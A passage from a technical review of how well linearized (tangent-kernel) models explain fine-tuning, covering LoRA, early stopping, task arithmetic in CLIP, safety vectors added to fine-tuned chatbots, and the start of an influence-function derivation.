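The experiments used RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA, the AdamW optimizer and the cross-entropy loss, although the theory is for plain gradient descent and the squared loss. The main comparison used two tasks, SST-2 and CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized models, which is zero when they give the same probabilities. The output gap is the distance in the bound above.

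| Penalty λ | CoLA: divergence | CoLA: accuracy (%) | SST-2: weight movement | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: divergence | SST-2: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 80.4 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 0.476 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
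| 50 | 0.106 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

On CoLA, a penalty of 5 is barely better than none, while a penalty of 10 cuts the divergence by a third with almost no change in accuracy. A penalty of 50 halves the divergence but lowers accuracy by five points, which is a large loss because labeling every sentence acceptable would already score about 69%.

The SST-2 results fit the theory less well. A penalty of 1 reduces the weight movement by almost four fifths, yet the output gap is larger than with no penalty. The gap falls below its unpenalized value only at penalties of 5 and above. The mismatch in the theorem may explain this. If the linearized model in the experiment was also unpenalized, a moderate penalty would push the two models apart. Whatever the cause, the distance the weights moved was a poor guide to how linear the run was.

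The remaining differences are also large. On SST-2 at λ = 10, the divergence is 0.43, the same as when one model gives an answer a probability of 90% and the other gives it 46%. These figures are averages, so a few examples with very large divergences may account for much of them. Still, SST-2 was among the most linear tasks in Malladi and colleagues' experiments, most of which used at most 64 training examples per class. Afzal and colleagues made ten passes over a far larger training set.

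The results support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. A strong enough penalty can bring the fine-tuning of a small model closer to a linearized model, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't mean linearization explains fine-tuning as people normally do it. Afzal and colleagues state in an appendix that their linearity analysis applies only to the penalized version. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, an abstract on the same research, states that a linear approximation does not always capture fine-tuning well.

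### Predicting results from 32 examples

When a run is linear, one can forecast its result from the kernel at θ0 without training. Afzal and colleagues compute the kernel of the LoRA weights on 32 random training examples and summarize it by its condition number,

C = (k_max + σ) / (k_min + σ)

where k_max and k_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues and σ is a small constant, set to 0.0001. Each eigenvalue gives the speed at which gradient descent removes one pattern of errors, so a large C means that it learns some patterns far more slowly than others. The calculation is cheap. For Yelp, a set of business reviews, it took 245 seconds, compared with 46,096 seconds for fine-tuning.

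Across tasks, the forecast does well. With LoRA on the query and value matrices of the first layer, two of the matrices that attention uses, the results were:

| Task | Condition number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 11,618 | 73.2 |
| SST-2 | 5,195 | 83.5 |
| Yelp | 274 | 88.2 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 179 | 89.6 |

Two of the three other choices of layers and matrices gave the same perfect ordering. The exception was layers 0 and 11, where Yelp had both a lower condition number and a lower accuracy than IMDb. Afzal and colleagues call the correlation for these layers perfect, which is true of evaluation loss but not of accuracy.

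The condition number is much less helpful for choosing which layers to train on a fixed task, which is the choice a developer usually faces. On IMDb it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on the layers and matrices trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The choice with the lowest condition number tied for the lowest accuracy. On SST-2 the condition number ranked the choices correctly, but the best and worst differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy. Afzal and colleagues attribute the failures to keeping σ fixed, and argue that it should vary with the number and kind of trainable weights.

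The ordering across tasks also does not hold on OPT-125M, a small model that generates text. IMDb had the lowest condition number, 210, but its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 82.1% for Yelp, which had a condition number of 310. Small differences in condition number mean little, because in one test the number ranged from 25.8 to 36.9 depending on which 32 examples were sampled.

The theory doesn't explain why the forecast works across tasks. It gives upper and lower bounds on the training error, and the upper bound is C² times the lower, where C is the condition number. CoLA had a condition number of 9,490 with layers 0 and 11, so its bounds differ by a factor of 90 million. The smallest eigenvalue was nearly always close to zero, so C mostly reflected the largest eigenvalue, k_max, and a larger k_max reduces the lower bound on the error. CoLA may simply be hard for small models and happen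 to have a kernel with a large top eigenvalue. Four tasks, three of them about the sentiment of reviews, are too few to rule this out.

### Why LoRA can preserve the kernel

LoRA restricts the rank of the weight change rather than its size. It freezes a weight matrix W0 and adds a product BA, where A turns the layer's input into r numbers and B turns those into a change in the layer's output. Usually A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and fine-tuning begins at the pretrained weights.

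Malladi and colleagues worked out how this affects the kernel. Let x be the layer's input and g the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output.

1. In full fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the matrix is g xᵀ. The layer therefore contributes (g · g′)(x · x′) to the kernel.
2. In LoRA, the gradient with respect to B is g (Ax)ᵀ. The gradient with respect to A contains B as a factor, so it is zero at the start.
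3. The layer now contributes (g · g′)(Ax · Ax′).

The only change is that Ax replaces x. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into enough dimensions nearly preserves inner products, so the two kernels should be close.

Because the lemma needs many dimensions, the proof requires a rank of at least 20c⁴ log N / ε², where N is the number of examples, ε the tolerated error and c a limit on the squared lengths of x and g. This bound doesn't depend on the model's width, but with c = 1, N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 it is about 13,800, while the hidden layers of RoBERTa-base are only 768 wide. At rank 8, a random Gaussian projection typically changes a vector's squared length by about half. LoRA usually covers many matrices, each with its own projection, so some of these errors cancel when the layers' contributions are added.

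In experiments on six tasks with 64 examples per class, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored within one point of each other. Kernel regression with the LoRA kernel matched regression with the full kernel on SST-2, at 89.2%, but scored 3.0 points lower on RTE and 2.5 lower on QQP. The LoRA projection seems to preserve most of the kernel information needed for classification.

Solving the linearized task requires a much lower rank than the proof uses to preserve the kernel. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Jang, Lee and Ryu. For a model with a single output and N training examples, the theorem guarantees a solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ N. With 1,000 examples, that rank is at most 44.

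### When the product form breaks linearity

The kernel derivation keeps B at zero throughout training. This is an approximation, because B has to change for the model to learn anything, and once B is nonzero, A receives a gradient too.

The simplest LoRA model is f = b·a·x, starting from a = 1 and b = 0. Full fine-tuning of the single weight w = b·a would be exactly linear, so any nonlinearity comes from LoRA. If the target at x = 1 is 0.1, small gradient steps bring b to about 0.1 and hardly change a, and the kernel a² + b² rises by 2%. If the target is 2, training ends at b ≈ 1.25 and a ≈ 1.60, and the kernel quadruples. LoRA's kernel is stable only while the update is small compared with the starting size of the matrix A. The distance penalty of Afzal and colleagues encourages small updates, since in their LoRA experiments it holds A near its random start and B near zero.

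Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, split each change in the layer's output into the effect of updating B, the effect of updating A, and the product of the two updates. When A starts random and the learning rate scales suitably with width and rank, the effect of updating B stays the same size while the other two terms shrink like 1/√r, where r is the rank. Raising the rank from 4 to 64 would therefore cut those two terms to a quarter. A then acts increasingly like a fixed random projection, as assumed in the kernel derivation. The analysis covers only a single LoRA layer trained with sign steps on one example, but measurements in *Stable-LoRA* (2026) are consistent with it. During real training, B grows rapidly from small values while the size of A stays steady, so B's updates dominate.

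Even if the layer's output is nearly linear in B, the whole network isn't, because the later layers transform that output nonlinearly. Chen and colleagues also choose learning rates that keep the changes in the layer's output from vanishing as the network widens, which is the opposite of lazy training.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, argue that linearization doesn't hold in most practical uses of LoRA. They distinguish full linearization, which in effect holds one factor fixed, from a milder version that is linear in the product BA but keeps the interaction between the factors. Their theorem covers the milder version as a special case, in which the curvature of the loss around the best update varies by less than a factor of two across low-rank directions. They expect few real tasks to meet this condition. In the general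 case, they prove without linearization that LoRA reaches either the best solution or a bad one with high rank and large weights, which would be easy to notice. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that LoRA's training dynamics are harder to characterize outside the lazy regime and less studied there.

Kim and colleagues also describe how weight decay, which practical LoRA training usually includes, acts as a distance penalty. Shrinking A and B towards zero penalizes the sum of the singular values of BA, which pulls the model back towards W0. Weight decay can also reduce the rank of the update. On SST-2, the best update had rank 749 without decay and rank 5 with a decay of 0.005. But a low-rank update can still be large, in which case the first-order approximation may fail.

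### Stopping early

Training for a short time also limits how far the weights move. People often fine-tune language models for only two to five passes through the data. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti use the tangent kernel to explain why so few passes can be enough.

For a linearized model, stopping early is close to adding a distance penalty. After T steps with learning rate η, gradient descent leaves a fraction (1 − ηk)ᵀ of the part of the error that belongs to an eigenvalue k, where T is an exponent. Training to the end with a penalty of strength λ leaves λ/(λ + k) of it, up to constants that depend on how the loss is written. Both methods remove the parts with large eigenvalues and leave most of the rest, and they roughly agree when λ = 1/(ηT). With that λ, early stopping leaves 90% and the penalty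 leaves 91% if ηkT is 0.1, and they leave 37% and 50% if it is 1. Sun and Raskutti write λ = ηT, but it should be the reciprocal, because longer training lets the weights move further.

In their proof for wide transformer decoders, the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linearized model is at most of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the embedding dimension, the length of the vectors that represent each piece of text. The best stopping time minimizes a sum of the form

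constant/(ηT) + g(T)

The first term falls as the model learns, while the second grows as changes in the kernel accumulate. At the best time to stop, the squared prediction error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of fine-tuning examples. One can't calculate that time for a real model, so Sun and Raskutti recommend stopping when the loss on held-out data no longer improves, though this doesn't show whether the linear approximation still holds.

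Unlike Malladi and colleagues, they don't assume that the pretrained model nearly solves the new task. Their proof instead requires the pretrained weights to lie within a distance of order 1/√d of the random weights from which pretraining began, which means pretraining itself must have been lazy. This restriction is severe because the features learned in pretraining are the main reason to start from a pretrained model. The proof by Malladi and colleagues doesn't have this restriction, so it is probably closer to real language models on this point.

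Sun and Raskutti tested one consequence of their theory on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a text-generating model with about ten times as many weights as RoBERTa-base. They computed the kernel on 100 examples from each task and measured how quickly its eigenvalues fall. If the j-th eigenvalue falls like j^(−2β), the theory predicts an error of order N^(−2β/(2β+1)), so tasks with a larger β should need fewer examples. Among the classification tasks, β was 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for MRPC and 0.51 for RTE. As predicted, the model needed the fewest examples for Amazon reviews and the most for RTE. It nearly reached its best accuracy on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples. The predicted order also held for three tasks that involve scoring how similar or related two sentences are, although the difference between the top two β values, 0.60 and 0.58, was within the margin of error.

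However, the predicted differences are small. With 2,000 examples and equal constants, the formula gives RTE an error only about 1.4 times that of the Amazon reviews. Recognizing entailment is also harder than telling a good review from a bad one, so the tasks could fall into the same order even if the kernel changed a great deal during fine-tuning.

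## Adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates

If you fine-tune a model separately on two tasks and add both sets of weight changes to the pretrained weights, the result often does well on both tasks. Experiments on CLIP, the model that matches images with text, show that updates can combine this way even when fine-tuning is not linear, although people sometimes argue that combining them requires linearity.

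A task vector is the difference between the fine-tuned and the pretrained weights, τ = θ* − θ0. Task arithmetic edits a model by adding scaled task vectors to the pretrained weights:

θ = θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + α_Tτ_T

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and three uses for it. Adding several task vectors to a model gives it several skills. Subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task, which is useful when the task is undesirable, such as producing toxic text. When four tasks form an analogy (A is to B as C is to D), combining the vectors of three of them can improve the model on the fourth without any data from it. Once the task vectors exist, none of these uses requires further training.

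In a linearized model, a task vector τ changes the output on x by ∇f(x; θ0) · τ, so adding τ₁ + τ₂ changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. Because adding updates also works in real models, several researchers suggested that fine-tuning keeps these models in the region where the first-order approximation holds.

### Testing the linear explanation on CLIP

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned three CLIP models on eight image tasks: recognizing cars, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, and two kinds of land use seen from above. Each run took 2,000 steps and changed only the part of CLIP that processes images. They then combined the task vectors in three ways:

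- In the ordinary model, they added the task vectors to the pretrained weights.
- For post-hoc linearization, they put the same task vectors into the linearized model.
- For tangent-space fine-tuning, they trained the linearized model itself on each task and added the resulting task vectors there.

To test addition, they summed all eight task vectors, multiplied the sum by a single α between 0 and 1, and measured average accuracy over the eight tasks. To test negation, they subtracted one task vector at a time, as strongly as they could while the model kept at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. Negation aims to make the model forget the target task, so lower accuracy on that task is better.

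| Accuracy (%) | Addition: ViT-B/32 | Addition: ViT-B/16 | Addition: ViT-L/14 | Negation: ViT-B/32 | Negation: ViT-B/16 | Negation: ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Post-hoc linearization | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

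Post-hoc linearization lowers accuracy by 14 points on ViT-B/32 and 10 points on ViT-L/14 when fine-tuning updates are added together. If ordinary fine-tuning were linear, accuracy would hardly change, so the ordinary model depends on higher-order terms that the linearized model drops. Much of the benefit of those terms remains after the updates are added.

Some of this loss occurs on the individual tasks, before the task vectors are combined. Normalized accuracy measures the combined model's accuracy as a share of what the individually fine-tuned models achieve. On ViT-B/32, it is 76.5% for the ordinary model and 81.9% after post-hoc linearization. These ratios imply that the individual models average about 93% accuracy in the ordinary case and only about 70% after linearization. Linearized CLIP is therefore much worse at the individual tasks but loses a smaller share of its accuracy when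 the task vectors are combined. Linearization also improves forgetting, since accuracy on the target task after negation is lower for all three models.

Tangent-space fine-tuning recovers most of the lost single-task accuracy. But a linearized model fitting a task well is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is linear, as in the a·b·x example.

Ordinary task vectors also need careful scaling. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ViT-B/32. When the vectors were summed with α = 1, the ordinary model scored 32.0%, well below the pretrained model. With the best α, it scored 73.5%. Tangent-space fine-tuning scored 76.7% with α = 1 and 78.8% with the best α, so scaling hardly mattered.

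The strongest evidence against the linear explanation comes from randomly initialized networks, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained on the same tasks. The ordinary ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% accuracy on the individual tasks, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. The network trained in its tangent space, which is exactly linear in its weights, averaged 27.8% on the individual tasks and 3.8% after addition. Linearity is therefore not enough to make task arithmetic work, and the results for ordinary CLIP show that it isn't necessary either.

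### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that task arithmetic depends on a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. Let Dᵢ be the set of inputs that belong to task i, and suppose that these sets don't overlap. The task vectors are disentangled if

f(x; θ0 + Σ α_tτ_t) = f(x; θ0 + αᵢτᵢ) for x in Dᵢ

f(x; θ0 + Σ α_tτ_t) = f(x; θ0) for x outside every task

over the range of coefficients one wants to use. On pictures of cars, in other words, only the task vector for cars has any effect. The definition concerns interference and not quality. A task vector that never changes the output would satisfy it perfectly and be useless.

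For two tasks, they measure the departure from this ideal by the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ_t E_{x from task t} [dist(f(x; θ0 + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

where the sum runs over the two tasks and E is the average over a task's inputs. For a classifier, dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. If adding the traffic-sign vector changes the prediction on 10% of car pictures, and adding the car vector changes it on 5% of traffic signs, the error is 0.15. In ordinary CLIP, the error is small near the pretrained weights and grows when the coefficients exceed 1. In linearized CLIP, it stays small over a larger region, which fits its higher normalized accuracy.

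A function can be disentangled without being linear. Take

f = a·b·u + c·d·v

with all four weights starting at 1, and let the inputs of task 1 have v = 0 and those of task 2 have u = 0. Suppose fine-tuning on task 1 raises a and b to 2, and fine-tuning on task 2 raises c and d to 2. On the input u = 1, v = 0, the output rises from 1 to 4 when we add the first task vector, and it stays at 4 when we add the second. With a coefficient α₁, it is (1 + α₁)² whatever the value of α₂. There is no interference at all, but the function is as curved as the earlier a·b·x example, and the linearized model still predicts 3 instead of 4.

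By contrast, the function f = w·(u + v) is exactly linear in its only weight, w, but adding its task vectors fails. Suppose w starts at 1. Task 1 requires an output of 2 at u = 1, v = 0, so its task vector is +1. Task 2 requires an output of 3 at u = 0, v = 1, so its task vector is +2. Adding both gives w = 4, and the output is 4 on both inputs. Scaling the vectors can't help, because the tasks require different outputs and the model produces the same output for both at any value of w.

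### How a kernel can keep tasks apart

In a linear model, adding τ₂ changes the output on a task 1 input x by ∇f(x; θ0) · τ₂. Linearity gives a simple formula for the interference but no reason for it to be zero. If gradient descent produced τ₂ in the linearized model, then τ₂ is a weighted sum of the gradients on task 2's training examples, as in the derivation of kernel regression. The interference is therefore

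Σ βᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training examples of task 2 and the βᵢ are numbers set by training. It disappears if the tangent kernel between the two tasks is zero. In the one-weight example, the kernel is 1 between the two tasks and also 1 within each of them, so training on one task affects both equally.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state the condition in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions, the patterns of outputs that gradient descent learns independently, each at its own speed. Take one input from each task. If the kernel matrix is

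[2 0; 0 3]

its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is localized, meaning that it is nonzero on only one task, and training on one input leaves the other alone. If the matrix is

[2 1; 1 2]

the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which spread over both tasks. Training then raises the second output by 0.5 for every 1 it adds to the first.

A kernel provably allows task arithmetic if it can represent each task using only eigenfunctions that are zero outside that task's inputs. The converse requires a further assumption, because eigenfunctions that extend beyond a task's inputs might cancel each other outside them. They can't cancel if they are linearly independent on every task's inputs. For example, when data is spread evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions of an untrained fully connected or convolutional network are sine waves. These waves extend around the whole ring and can't cancel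 on just part of it, so task arithmetic is impossible in this case.

To see whether CLIP's eigenfunctions are localized, they computed the kernel of the pretrained ViT-B/32 on 200 images from each dataset. For each image, they added up the squared values of the eigenfunctions used for one task. With aerial photographs as the task and cars as the control, the total was clearly higher for the aerial photographs than for the cars. The localization was much weaker in a randomly initialized network.

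"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" concludes that CLIP can do task arithmetic because of these localized eigenfunctions. This is well supported for linearized CLIP. But the ordinary model also depends on higher-order terms that the kernel at θ0 doesn't capture, so localization can explain only part of how ordinary task vectors combine.

It is also unclear which part of pretraining produces disentanglement. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) lists the effects of the training data and the training algorithm as open questions. CLIP's training on image captions isn't essential. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet labels, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 54.9% accuracy after the task updates were added. Tangent-space fine-tuning reached 41.8%, even though it kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy (66.1%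 compared with 52.2%). Its accuracy on the individual tasks was too low for the reduced interference to make up the difference.

### Training for disentanglement

If interference is the problem, one can penalize it during fine-tuning. Porrello and colleagues do this for linearized models. Let J(x) contain the gradients of the network's last-layer activations on x. Adding a task vector τ changes these activations by J(x)τ, so the average squared change on another task's inputs is

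τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

The penalty discourages changes only in the directions that matter to the other task. Someone who holds the data for that task can compute G once and share it instead of the data. But G has a row and a column for every weight in the network, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it separately for each layer and store only two small matrices per layer. They estimated these matrices for all eight tasks in about four minutes, using 128 images per task.

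On ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the accuracy of tangent-space fine-tuning after addition from 78.8% to 86.0%. In the negation test, it lowered accuracy on the target task from 9.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 60.5% to 62.4%. Both versions are exactly linear, so greater linearity can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that much of the remaining error in the unpenalized version came from interference.

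A practical drawback of the method is that one must know the other tasks before training. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, instead compute a single G from a large and varied collection of images or web text. They also fine-tune an ordinary network, training it to reproduce the activations of a linearized model that is training alongside it. After addition, the ordinary network scored 88.3% on ViT-B/32 and 92.7% on ViT-L/14, compared with 86.1% and 91.6% for the penalized linearized models of Porrello and colleagues.

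Sommariva and colleagues then removed each part of the method to see what it contributed. Copying the linearized model contributed most to making the network respond linearly to weight changes, and the penalty contributed most to confining each update to its own task's inputs. The penalty alone came closer to the full method's accuracy than copying alone did, so confining the updates seems to matter more than linearity. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because a penalty on the update may also keep the weights near θ0, where the network is closer to linear. The full method takes about three times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory.

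*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that takes less compute and needs no information about other tasks. For each layer's update ΔW, it penalizes the difference between ΔWᵀΔW and the identity matrix, which pushes the columns of the update to be orthogonal and of unit length. On ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the accuracy of ordinary task vectors after addition from 70.3% to 73.4%, and their normalized accuracy from 78% to 94%.

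The second improvement, in the share of single-task accuracy that the combined model retains, comes mainly from the individual models becoming less accurate. Dividing the combined model's accuracy by its normalized accuracy suggests that the individual models fell from about 91% to about 78%. On ViT-L/14, normalized accuracy reached 100%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference. The combined model did improve there, from 84.1% to 88.2%, but the same calculation suggests that the penalty also lowered the individual models' accuracy from about 94% to 88%.

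They explain disentanglement by proposing that pretrained models use separate internal features for separate tasks, which would make the columns of the weight matrices orthogonal. They find that the angles between columns in CLIP cluster tightly around 90 degrees. But random vectors with several hundred entries are also nearly orthogonal, usually to within a few degrees, and randomly initialized networks fail at task arithmetic. Orthogonal columns are therefore weak evidence for specialized features.

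Other methods restrict which weights can change. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) trains a sparse subset of the weights, chosen because changing them has little effect on the outputs for any task. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, train only the attention matrices. On ViT-B/32, this gave 78.4% accuracy after the updates were added, compared with 76.3% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. In their tests, post-hoc linearization also reduced performance less after attention-only fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, and they attribute the improvement to this more linear behaviour.

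When they trained the attention layers and the fully connected layers together, including the biases, adding the updates still gave 77.8%. Those layers hold most of a transformer's weights, so the difference between this method and ordinary fine-tuning can't simply be that attention is unusually linear.

### Does the advantage of linearization last?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that the advantage of tangent-space fine-tuning shrinks as models grow. They suggest that larger models train more lazily, as very wide networks do. Later papers repeated the comparison. The table shows how many percentage points better tangent-space fine-tuning did than ordinary fine-tuning after the updates were added, using the best α.

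| Study | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | 6.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Porrello and colleagues | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

All four studies find the smallest advantage on ViT-L/14, but this is limited evidence about scale. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image, so the table contains only one substantial increase in size, to a network of roughly 300 million weights. On that network, the advantage disappears when ordinary fine-tuning uses the penalty of Liu and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning then reached 88.2%, compared with 87.5% for tangent-space fine-tuning with the penalty and 86.2% without it.

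Linearized models still do better at negation, where the aim is to lower accuracy on the target task. In the original experiments, tangent-space fine-tuning left target accuracy lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, by 13.1 points on ViT-B/32, 7.9 on ViT-B/16 and 10.1 on ViT-L/14. The newer methods haven't closed this gap. Sommariva and colleagues' network does better than penalized linearized models at addition, but with ViT-L/14 it still gets 11.7% on the target tasks after negation, compared with 3.2% for Porrello and colleagues' linearized models.

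A likely reason is that subtracting an update doesn't undo its higher-order effects. In the a·b·x example, with both weights starting at 1, adding the task vector (1, 1) raises the output from 1 to 4, and subtracting it lowers the output to 0. The linearized model gives changes of +2 and −2, and the quadratic term adds 1 to each, making them +3 and −1. During fine-tuning, the model's behaviour is also only evaluated in the direction of +τ, so training doesn't ensure that −τ has a sensible effect.

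The results for language models are mixed. Porrello and colleagues combined task vectors for six tasks on T5-base, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. Tangent-space fine-tuning scored 76.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 75.7%. Sommariva and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, used the same model and benchmark but found that ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, at 78.2% compared with 76.4% for tangent-space fine-tuning. Neither difference is large enough to establish an advantage.

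Jin and colleagues tested Flan-T5-base, a relative of T5 with 222 million weights, on seven language tasks. Their results average 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 77.8% for tangent-space fine-tuning and 85.3% for training only the attention matrices, which was best on every task. It was also the fastest to train, taking about 10 minutes compared with 18 for ordinary fine-tuning and 41 for tangent-space fine-tuning. A linearized model must compute a derivative alongside every output, so it also takes two to three times as much computation to run after training, which would be a serious drawback for a large language model.

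### Safety vectors

Developers would like to use the same arithmetic to change how a model behaves. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The edited model produced toxic text less often, with little change in fluency. But fluency is a limited check on side effects, because a model can write smoothly after losing factual knowledge or the ability to discuss toxicity when someone has a good reason to ask about it.

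Adding a vector can also restore safety a model has lost. Fine-tuning a chatbot on an ordinary skill such as programming often weakens its tendency to refuse harmful requests. RESTA, a method from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. Across the fine-tuned models tested, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 17.9% to 4.6%, with little loss of performance on the models' other tasks. The benefit extended to kinds of harm the vector hadn't been trained on, and to questions in Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English.

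Later tests were less favourable. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) reports that RESTA works much less well on models whose safety has been badly damaged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, applied it to models fine-tuned for three subjects and measured the share of unsafe responses:

| Unsafe responses (%) | Code | Mathematics | Medicine |
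|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 80.2 | 47.1 | 8.3 |
| With RESTA's safety vector added | 2.0 | 4.2 | 23.3 |

The safety vector worked very well on the code and mathematics models, but this didn't predict its effect on the medical model, where it nearly tripled unsafe responses. If the models were linear, the vector would change the output on a given request by the same amount in all three. So either the vector interacts with the medical update, or it has the wrong effect on medical requests even by itself. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

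Wu and colleagues train the safety vector in the tangent space, which they expect to separate safety more cleanly from other skills. They then adjust the vector's strength in different parts of the model to limit interference. On medical questions, using language models much bigger than T5-base, they report an unsafe rate of 0.2% and a utility score of 0.738, compared with 4.8% and 0.569 for the best earlier method. But their method changes both the training and the merging, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement is due to linearization.

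Disentanglement is also hard to apply to safety, because its definition assumes that each task has its own inputs. That is a fair description of traffic signs and satellite photographs, but harmful and harmless requests are often much more alike. Someone asking for a program that encrypts files may want to protect their own data or to hold someone else's to ransom. A good safety vector has to change the answer to one request and not the other, even though their gradients may be very similar. If they are, the kernel between the two requests is large, and a tangent-space update that makes the model refuse one will tend to make it refuse the other. An average utility score may miss this if few of its questions are close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

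Some behaviours, such as helpfulness and brevity, are meant to affect every answer. When combining task vectors for these behaviours, the goal is for their effects to add up predictably rather than to be disentangled, and linearity is useful for that. Sommariva and colleagues made one task vector for helpfulness and another for brevity on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chatbot with about a billion weights. They trained each with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They then added the whole helpfulness vector and between zero and five times the brevity vector to the model.

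When a separate reward model scored the answers, vectors from tangent-space training and vectors from an ordinary model trained to imitate a linearized one gave similarly good trade-offs between the two qualities. Models built with either kind of vector ranked the better answer of a pair first more often than models built with ordinary task vectors or a single model trained on the mixed data, and tangent-space training did slightly better than imitation. The paper describes the study as preliminary, and it didn't test whether either kind of vector changed the model's refusals.

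## Tracing outputs to training data with a linearized model

When a fine-tuned model gives an odd answer, its developers may want to know which training examples were responsible. One precise version of this question is what the model would have answered without those examples. The developers could find out by retraining, but each set of suspect examples would need its own training run. Data attribution methods try to predict the result without retraining. Many of them use a linear approximation around the weights at the end of training, θ*, so they can work even when the approximation around the starting weights, θ0, fails.

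### The influence function

Let L(zᵢ, θ) be the loss on training example i, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. If one example, z_m, gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ) and ends at θ*(ε). Setting ε = −1/N removes the example.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ*(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. This gives H dθ*/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J.
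3. Solve for the change in the weights: dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).
4. Apply the chain rule to an output f of the model:

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

This is the classical influence function. The gradient on the right is the example's pull on the weights. H⁻¹ amplifies that pull in directions where the loss is flat, because moving the weights in those directions barely raises the loss on the other examples. The gradient on the left converts the change in weights into a change in output.

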